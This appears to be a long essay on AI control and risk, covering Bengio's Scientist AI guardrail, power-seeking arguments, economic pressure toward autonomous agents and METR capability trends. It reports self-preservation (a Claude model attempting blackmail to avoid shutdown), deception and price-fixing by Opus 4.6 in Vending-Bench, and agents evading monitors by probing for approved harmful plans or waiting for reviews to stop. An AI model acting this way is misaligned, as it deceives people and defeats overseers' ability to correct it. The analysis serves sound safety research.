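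### Whether training could still produce hidden goals

Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but it produced people who want many other things. Training that selects only for good predictions might similarly produce a network with aims of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is very unlikely.

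They begin with all the predictors that training might start from, almost none of which would be dangerous. They then group predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. They prove that

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the formula would guarantee nothing.

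Their case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. To help with a long plot, an AI would have to report a low risk at every dangerous step and give consistent answers throughout. Suppose a plot needs 20 particular underestimates, and a tenth of random predictors make each one. If the errors are independent, only one predictor in 100 billion billion makes all 20. But the argument depends on dangerous errors having separate causes. A single flaw, such as a failure to recognise a whole class of poisons, could cause all 20, and the share might then be close to one in ten.

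They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, and so doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. They formalise this as a symmetry, in which swapping two futures that are equally likely on the evidence should make no difference to training. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and each prediction influences the next step. The symmetry rules out a predictor that always steers the point to a particular spot on the right, because that predictor treats left and right differently, but it allows one that always steers the point to the centre.

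Dangerous predictors could also become more common by accident, if whatever makes a network good at predicting also tends to give it goals. Bengio and colleagues include this possibility in C. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis might expect C to be large, since they think highly capable systems tend to seek power. The proof assumes that C is limited, so it can't settle this disagreement.

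A related problem is that a network's answers may leave out information it has learned. Scientist AI would have to state the reasons behind its more considered answers in ordinary language and give each reason a probability, which would make it harder to hide a conclusion behind a plausible explanation. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, since the explanations could still leave out some of what the network has learned.

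### What exists so far

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he announced LawZero on 3 June 2025. It started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers.

The case that Scientist AI would be safe is still theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions. One essential step, labelling claims and facts, has no complete procedure yet. The 2026 paper sets out only what the labelling must achieve. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had used the proposed method for finding theories only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

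LawZero reports on its research page that existing language models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The models could often identify exactly which sentence the disturbance had affected. Similar disturbances occur in training, and a model that could recognise training might behave differently during it. These findings concern a possible danger in ordinary models and don't show whether Scientist AI would work.

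In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Until those tests produce results, nobody can say how capable such a system would be or whether it would stay free of goals.

### Checking what agents do

Bengio expects companies to build agents anyway, so he also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent can take it. The guardrail considers what the safety rules might mean, estimates the chance that the action would break them, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. For example, a rule against damaging a river might or might not cover warming the water by one degree. The guardrail would block a discharge of warm water if any reasonably plausible reading of the rule forbade it.

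Even a very low threshold lets some harm through if an agent acts often enough. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and the guardrail allows each one at up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. The expected number of harms is then at most

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days. If the guardrail's estimates are ten times too low, the expected number could be as high as one a day. Most actions would probably be much safer than the threshold, so the real figures should be lower. But if the harm in question were a catastrophe, the threshold would have to be far stricter. Allowing at most one expected harm in a century would take a threshold of about 1 in 365 million, and it is doubtful that anyone could check whether estimates that small were accurate.

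A fixed threshold can also block helpful actions. A patient may have a 30 per cent chance of dying without treatment and a 10 per cent chance with it. A guardrail based only on the 10 per cent would block the treatment. The 2026 paper therefore compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. The treatment lowers the odds of death from about 0.43 to 0.11, so the guardrail would allow it.

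An agent that wants to get past the guardrail could search for harmful plans that the guardrail mistakenly approves. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 500. An agent that submits 1,000 independently varied harmful plans has about an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If people shut the agent down after ten refusals, that chance falls to about 2 per cent, so recording refusals is as important as issuing them. The agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so the guardrail has to assess where an action might lead as well as its immediate effects.

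People also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition no powerful optimiser could get around would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because Scientist AI wouldn't try to exploit it. However, the agent that the guardrail checks might try to exploit it.

According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, and he plans to demonstrate the method first and then ask donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. Until someone does, any Scientist AI would probably be weaker than the best agents. Researchers have tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones. Broadly, the judges can still be useful, especially when two strong models argue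 opposite sides, but they tend to make more mistakes as the difference in ability grows. How quickly they get worse depends a lot on the task.

Relying on the guardrail alone would be unwise. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several overlapping safeguards, alongside independent verification and controls on how the whole system operates. Additional safeguards add protection only if they fail for different reasons. Two guardrails trained on the same data, for example, might both approve the same dangerous action.

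### A loop around a predictor

Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program. The program queries the AI for what a person trying to win a certain contract would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the query, and repeats the process. The predictor has no goal of winning the contract, but the whole system pursues it as an agent would. The system may also seek money and influence, because a person trying to win a contract would. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals, even without any reward.

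The designers reply that the goal would at least be visible in the program around the predictor, where people could read it, and that a guardrail could check every step. This is an improvement on an agent whose goals are hidden in billions of numbers. But it protects only against agents whose owners keep the guardrail. Someone who stole a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail, so the designers also rely on security and law. Their 2026 proof doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

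### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can make itself true. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if people believe it is sound. If a trusted AI puts the chance at 50 per cent or more, depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the real chance becomes 80 per cent. A forecast of either 5 or 80 per cent would therefore be accurate. An AI that aims only at accuracy could give either, and its choice would determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

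Some forecasts make themselves wrong by changing what people do. For example, a forecast of at least 50 per cent for a traffic jam might keep so many drivers at home that the chance falls to 20 per cent, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 70 per cent. No forecast would then be accurate. The closest would be just under 50 per cent, which is still about 20 points too low.

One solution in the 2025 paper is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The question about the bank then has one answer, 5 per cent, and the AI has no influence on events. This works for the bank because the answer would keep people calm. For the traffic jam, the method would give a misleading answer of 70 per cent if drivers behaved the same with no forecast as with a low one. In the 2026 version, the AI is allowed to consider the effects of its forecast, and a separate program chooses between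 the accurate forecasts using rules that people have written and checked. The program could, for example, choose the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast is accurate, it can choose one that comes close. In the bank example, the people who write the rules would be deciding what happens to the depositors' money.

### People who use the tool to take power

An AI with no goals of its own can serve anyone's, including those of an officer planning a coup. The officer could ask which commanders would stay loyal to the government, which announcements would keep crowds at home, and how quickly foreign powers would react. Honest and accurate answers would make the coup more dangerous. People would still control the AI in the sense that someone could switch it off, but most people might lose control over their future to the few who owned the AI.

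Bengio accepts that the design doesn't prevent this. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he told Fortune in January 2026 that even a safe method could be misused and needs strong governance. LawZero has therefore recruited people with experience of human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions. A guardrail could refuse the officer's questions, but whoever runs the system can change the threshold or remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper says that technical solutions alone can't deal with these risks, and calls for regulation and international treaties.

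An obedient agent poses the same danger, so the danger isn't a reason to prefer agents. But because of it, proving that an AI has no goals would only partly settle whether humanity keeps control. Bengio and colleagues also think people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against hostile ones that others have built. They suggest using Scientist AI to find out whether anyone could build such an agent safely.

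### Whether agents learn better

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs, partly for technical reasons. An agent can choose what to learn from, which calculations to do and which experiments to run. Branwen counted these choices as actions, and argued that a system that learns to make them well will become more intelligent than one that learns from whatever people supply.

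A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a metal part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and engineers want to know that temperature to within one degree. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs ten tests. If the test temperatures are random, it needs about 2,000 tests to narrow the range to an average of one degree.

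Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help to choose experiments without being an agent. Scientist AI can estimate how much the result of each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would give the same result under both scores zero. One with a 90 per cent chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10 per cent chance under the other scores about 0.53 bits, where one bit would show for certain which theory is true. The system suggests experiments with high scores, and people decide which to carry out.

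This reply answers much of Gwern's argument about data, since people could run the same ten tests that an agent would have chosen to run on the metal part. But Gwern is partly right, because a system that scores experiments by how much it would learn from them prefers some actions to others. If it could act freely, it might interfere with an experiment to get a more informative result. The designers recognise this danger and would not let it consider experiments that involve such interference.

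Their reply is weaker where learning takes millions of quick choices, as it does in reinforcement learning. Scientist AI would do some trial and error internally, since it would learn to search for useful theories and explanations. But it couldn't learn by running a business or breaking into a computer network and seeing what happened. Avoiding that practice removes a source of dangerous goals, but it may also leave the system less skilled at those tasks. A fair test would give Scientist AI and an agent the same computing power and compare their skills. That won't be possible until someone has trained a Scientist AI at that scale.

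## Economic pressure toward autonomous AI and tasks that reward gaining power

Companies already pay for agents, although they don't yet know whether a predictor without goals can match one. Many people who worry about AI expect competition to make agents more common and more independent. They expect that competition will lead companies to replace tools with agents, and that companies will give those agents work that they succeed at by gaining money, influence or access.

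Autonomous AI and tasks that reward gaining power don't have to go together. A hospital might let an agent plan its cleaning rota unsupervised, which gives the agent autonomy but hardly any power. A bank might ask an AI tool which competitor to buy but leave the purchase to its directors, so the task concerns power but the AI isn't an agent. The risk to human control is greatest when an autonomous AI has a task that rewards gaining power, for example when an agent runs an investment fund by itself.

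### Why companies pay for agents

Grace attributes the demand for agents to the labour they save. A tool might do nearly all the thinking an agent does, but a person still has to decide how to achieve the objective and ask the tool for each piece. An agent does this planning too. Suppose a property company handles 6,000 tenant complaints a year, and each takes an employee 15 minutes, even with a tool that drafts replies. At $40 an hour, that costs $60,000 a year. An agent that read the complaints, booked the plumbers and confirmed the repairs could save most of that money.

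Autonomous AI can also finish the job faster, because it doesn't have to wait for people to review its work. If one property company uses its savings to cut fees, landlords will move to it, and other companies must cut their own costs or lose business. They then have a reason to copy it, even if every company would have preferred to keep people in charge.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan and understand how power works in the real world. The first, which he gives the most weight, is that such systems would be useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, often with few chances for trial and error. The second is that training one general agent and adapting it to each job may be the cheapest way to automate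 many jobs, including some that don't need an agent. He compares this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so companies make flammable tables even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. The third is that planning may emerge unintentionally in training.

Carlsmith is cautious about these arguments. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require an agent, and people have often guessed wrong about which abilities a task needs. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* also warns that goal-directed AI will probably seem necessary more often than it is. Carlsmith would find it a substantial comfort if agents turned out to have no special advantage.

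As with Drexler's AI services, companies could also build an agent out of parts that aren't agents. In Carlsmith's example, separate systems propose business plans, predict their earnings, predict whether people would judge them legal and ethical, and divide the chosen plan into jobs. Together, these systems do the work of a chief executive. A person could do the ethical check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove that person as the other parts get faster.

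He also quotes Gwern Branwen, who argues on both commercial and technical grounds that customers want results more than advice, just as someone who asks for directions would rather already be at the destination. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### Work in which success means gaining power

In some jobs, the employer is paying for power. A trading agent succeeds by making money, and a campaigning agent by winning votes and donors. An offensive cyber operation succeeds by getting into other people's computers, and an army by destroying the enemy's means of resistance. Bales and colleagues mention in a footnote that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case the worry about power-seeking would not depend on instrumental convergence.

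Whether an AI is dangerous depends less on its job than on whether its instructions include a point at which it has done enough. Human fund managers and generals do the same work. An agent told to deliver a pint of milk by nine o'clock has nothing left to do after that, but an agent told to maximise a company's profit can always find a use for more customers, more loans or more of its suppliers' secrets. Many commercial goals are open-ended in this way, although most employers also expect their staff to obey the law.

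Competition can spread dishonest methods if they are among the most profitable. Suppose 100 companies use AI sales agents, and the five agents that mislead customers earn the most. If their owners look only at sales figures, they may never learn why those agents do so well. The other companies will copy those agents, even though no one asked for dishonest selling.

Companies already use AI in some of this work. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* lists automated trading and market operations among the uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in early 2026. The systems monitored market positions, proposed investments and kept traders informed. These uses don't necessarily give the AI control of the money, because a trader may still have to approve each proposal.

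### Whether other goals also lead to power

If instrumental convergence holds, the worry extends to agents whose jobs have nothing to do with power. An agent told to cure a disease or tidy a warehouse could also benefit from more money, more computers and fewer interruptions. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

Carlsmith's evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide and seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to control objects. The hiders learned to take blocks and wall themselves in. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. But the simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith notes that the trainers weren't trying to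 discourage this behaviour.

He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. An AI that manages an electricity grid might, because of a fault in its goals, send power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm without the AI trying to gain control of anything. Developers will also penalise any grab for power they can see during training, so agents may get into the habit of not considering such plans.

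In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Anyone predicting what an AI will do has to consider the effort, the risk of failure and the alternatives as well as the benefit. Grace similarly argues that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but trying to control it would take so much effort that it isn't worth considering. She accepts that taking over would be easier for an AI, but asks how much easier.

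Gallow then tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Its choices show a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or improving its own mind. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

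In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents so unconcerned about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A small error in an agent's goals wouldn't be enough to make it that unconcerned. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it might still care far more about not harming them.

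Thorstad supports this with a test of GPT-4o, an older language model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that developers no longer have to write every moral rule into a system by hand. It is weaker evidence of how a system will act, since a model, like a person in an interview, can give the right answer and behave badly later. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an Anthropic system report describing Claude's attempt to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

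### Counting possible goals

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The best-known result, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many possible goals favour each choice. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or keep running and choose among 99 others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so there is a 99 per cent chance that it does best by staying on.

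Thorstad replies with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states, the same reasoning gives a 99 per cent chance that the agent will prefer to go there. It would follow that developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. This sounds absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting about equally. If so, the number of outcomes an option offers is weak evidence of whether an agent will choose it.

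He also objects that an agent acts on its actual goals, and we learn little about it by imagining those goals rearranged. Most rearrangements of a nurse's values might lead her to leave her patients, but her actual values don't. The theorem matters only if there is some reason to think that training could easily have produced the other goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that it often can't predict what an agent will choose. For example, a post at a bank and a seat on a city council each make possible some things that the other doesn't, so which one is more useful depends on what the agent wants. But if one option would let the agent bring about any outcome, that option is at least as good as the others for every goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts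 more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

This makes the thesis more informative about a superintelligence than about the agents companies use today. The thesis also depends on how people treat AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a desire for survival or power would be more dangerous in agents if people constantly replaced them with better models and routinely frustrated their goals. People might treat agents much like this in ordinary commercial use.

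Goertzel's criticism applies here too, since companies don't choose goals at random. They can choose narrow goals with deadlines, such as delivering milk. Grace notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so employers may have little use for agents that do. But companies can also choose profit as a goal, and money is almost always useful for pursuing it.

### Why employers might hold back

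Grace argues that economic pressure doesn't favour the most single-minded agents. She imagines a range of systems, from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. She expects employers to want AI that falls somewhere in between, because they often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. An AI could make forecasts and business plans, like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, without looking for every possible way to increase the company's profits.

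A commenter on her essay replied that competition would erode this preference, because an AI told to behave as the best possible investor will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. This is plausible for trading, where a fund can measure its returns every day, but less convincing for an airline or a hospital, which could lose far more from one bizarre decision than it would gain from many slightly better ones.

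Employers also have less reason to use agents they can't trust. A slightly misaligned agent does the job less well, and an employer who can't tell whether an agent is misaligned has to allow for the possibility even when it isn't. Grace therefore expects employers to give some jobs to people with tools instead, if agents are only a little better and trust matters.

As Grace pointed out, the AI's earnings would go to its owner, but the AI could still control how they are used. If a fund's owner lets an agent reinvest all the profits, the agent decides what happens to a growing sum that legally belongs to her. She keeps control only if she could take the money back and would notice when she should.

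### When it pays to stop checking

A company can estimate whether a human review is worth its cost. Suppose an agent approves contracts with suppliers, and a person reviews each one for $45. Without the review, there is an additional chance p that a contract will lose the company $10,000. Dropping the review pays if

p × $10,000 < $45,

which means that p must be below 0.45 per cent, or about one contract in 222.

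The limit depends on the stakes. If a mistake could cost $10 million, dropping the review would save money only if it raised the risk of a bad contract by less than about one in 222,000. Companies will therefore probably stop reviewing small decisions long before large ones. As agents become more reliable, companies will leave a wider range of decisions unreviewed.

Finding out whether an agent is reliable enough takes time. If the company keeps the reviews for a trial period and finds no costly mistake in about 665 contracts, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such mistakes is below 0.45 per cent. That assumes the agent behaves the same way after the reviews stop, but an agent that was waiting for them to stop before misbehaving would also pass the trial.

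The sum also leaves out harm to everybody else. Suppose each bad contract costs the company $10,000 and costs other people $90,000, perhaps because a supplier dumps waste in a river. With 20,000 contracts a year and an additional risk of 0.2 per cent, the results of dropping the reviews would be:

| Effect over a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saved on reviews | $900,000 |
| The company's losses from 40 bad contracts | $400,000 |
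| The company's net gain | $500,000 |
| Harm to other people | $3,600,000 |

If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the reviews unless the risk was below 0.045 per cent. Grace accepts that, for this reason, companies will probably use more agency than is best for society, though she doesn't expect them to use a very high degree of it. Strict legal liability would make companies account for the harm from ordinary accidents. It would do much less to make them account for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, because the company would go bankrupt and leave most of the harm unpaid.

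### How much work people hand over

Anthropic counts a use of Claude as automation if the person mostly hands over the task rather than working on it with Claude. In September 2025, it reported that automation made up 77 per cent of business uses through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, and about 50 per cent of uses of its chat service.

People have not moved steadily towards automation since then. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations in the chat service were augmentation and 45 per cent automation, whereas automation had been more common in Anthropic's previous report. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53 per cent. PPC Land also reports that the share of automation among API uses fell sharply over the same period, but attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. The figures are also a poor measure of how much power AI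 gains, because someone who asks for a translation and leaves counts as automating, although the AI gains no influence over anything.

The consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies ran from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent use grew fast, but only among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* gives the survey's figure for earnings.

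| Share of respondents reporting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling agents, large organisations | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |
| Some effect of AI on earnings | 37% | 37% |

Even in the areas where agents are most common, few organisations use them widely. Of all respondents, 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

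Large companies have expanded their use of agents, although the share of respondents who see an effect on earnings has not grown. These companies may be investing ahead of the benefits, copying competitors, or overestimating what agents can do. The earnings figure covers AI of every kind, so it can't show whether agents themselves raise earnings. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value and poor risk controls, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*.

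Armed forces have a reason for autonomy that most companies lack. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a pilot may lose control just before the drone reaches its target. Software can then keep the drone on course. In a 2025 report on autonomous warfare for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that this software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A person usually still chose the target. But an army that gains this much from automating the last stage of an attack has a strong incentive to try automating the earlier stages, especially if its enemy does so first.

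### AI systems that run a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put them in charge of small businesses. Its Vending-Bench (2025) is a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But the models were erratic. In one run, a model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

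Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine business, with some suppliers who overcharge or cheat. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with roughly $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send the money. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices and directed them to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones secret.

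These results don't establish that the model had a drive for power. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so its pursuit of money could have been obedience. There were also signs that the model had detected it was in a simulation, where lying to a customer may be no worse than bluffing at cards. To distinguish obedience from a drive for power, researchers could tell the same model to earn $1,000 honestly and then stop. If it went on lying and hoarding money, obedience would not explain its behaviour.

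Obedience isn't reassuring in itself, though. The instruction didn't mention cheating, and the model inferred that it was acceptable. Many real employers also ask for the highest possible profit and assume their staff will understand the unstated limits.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI model run a real shop. During the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and other goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, email suppliers, talk to customers and change prices. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15.

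An agent with a strong drive to accumulate money wouldn't have given away as much as Claudius did. Claudius seems to have kept a habit of pleasing people from its training as an assistant. It was also a weaker model than Opus 4.6 and had a different instruction, so comparing the two can't show what caused the difference.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better software for tracking stock and costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Adding an AI chief executive helped little because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Procedures helped more, such as requiring the system to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This fits Grace's expectation that employers will want agents that follow rules. Staff could still talk the system into bad deals, which would be a serious weakness in a business with less friendly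 customers.

### Losing influence without a rival

People could lose power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

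A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work. If companies that run on AI paid 90 per cent of the taxes, ministers would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters. People could still vote, but they would have much less leverage over a government that ignored them, because a general strike would hardly affect the economy and an army of drones would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

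Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits lobbying for weaker regulation, which lets them replace more people. AI systems may also write more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. In the argument from inferiority, people hand decisions to better decision-makers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might be unable to take those decisions back because they would have lost the bargaining power they once had as workers and taxpayers.

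One objection is that people would still own the companies and the AI. Shareholders would become richer, and governments could make everyone a shareholder by giving them part of the profits. This weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a small group of owners might keep control while nearly everyone else lost it. Ownership also depends on governments and courts continuing to enforce it.

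Countries that live off oil offer a partial comparison, since their governments can pay their bills without taxing most of the population. Several are autocracies that spend heavily on keeping their citizens quiet. But Norway stayed a democracy as it grew rich from oil, probably because its institutions were already strong before it found oil. If the comparison holds, the rules a country has in place before AI replaces most of its workers matter a great deal.

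A gradual loss of control is also hard to prevent by banning dangerous steps, because no single step looks very dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this difficulty in reply to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that slowly accumulating risks may need different treatment from sudden ones. They add that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely.

Societies sometimes refuse to automate. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that Cappelen and colleagues attribute to worries about automation. More often, resistance has only delayed the change, as it did when English textile workers opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century. A country that reserved most jobs for people by law would probably grow more slowly than its rivals, so if countries agreed to pass such laws, each would be tempted to abandon the agreement.

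## Whether alignment research can keep pace

Competition would matter less if researchers could show that an autonomous AI was safe before a company deployed it. Alignment research would be mature enough for human control once researchers could show this even for a system more capable than themselves. Ordinary testing isn't enough, because an agent that waits until a test is over to misbehave would pass.

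Alignment methods need to be ready before the systems that require them. Suppose the methods are five years away and the systems six. If AI development then becomes one and a half times as fast while alignment research continues at the same pace, the systems will arrive in four years, one year before the methods.

### How fast AI is improving

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a system's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person takes. METR times professionals on the tasks, gives each AI system several attempts, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

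chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR published another update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning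 took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

These numbers are less exact than they look. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under 3 hours to over 12. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

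The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, since an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

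AI does worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers do similar work when they decide how to examine a system and whether an argument for its safety holds.

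Agents also manage much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. He is right that the chart overstates what AI can do, since an AI that could do half of all week-long tasks would not fail at most three-hour ones. It is less clear that growth was slow, because OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter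 ones in March. Unless the tasks became easier in some other way, the length the agents could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in those seven months.

### What a year of delay is worth

If task length doubles every d months, it grows in T months by a factor of

2^(T/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
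| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

With a doubling time of four months, a year contains three doublings. An AI that can do a week's work today would be able to do eight weeks' work a year from now and 64 weeks' work two years from now.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He hoped this would give them an extra year or two. At the four-month rate, that is three to six doublings, so safety researchers would face systems with horizons an eighth to a sixty-fourth as long as on the same date without a slowdown. Companies could gain a year without stopping completely if they worked at half speed for two years.

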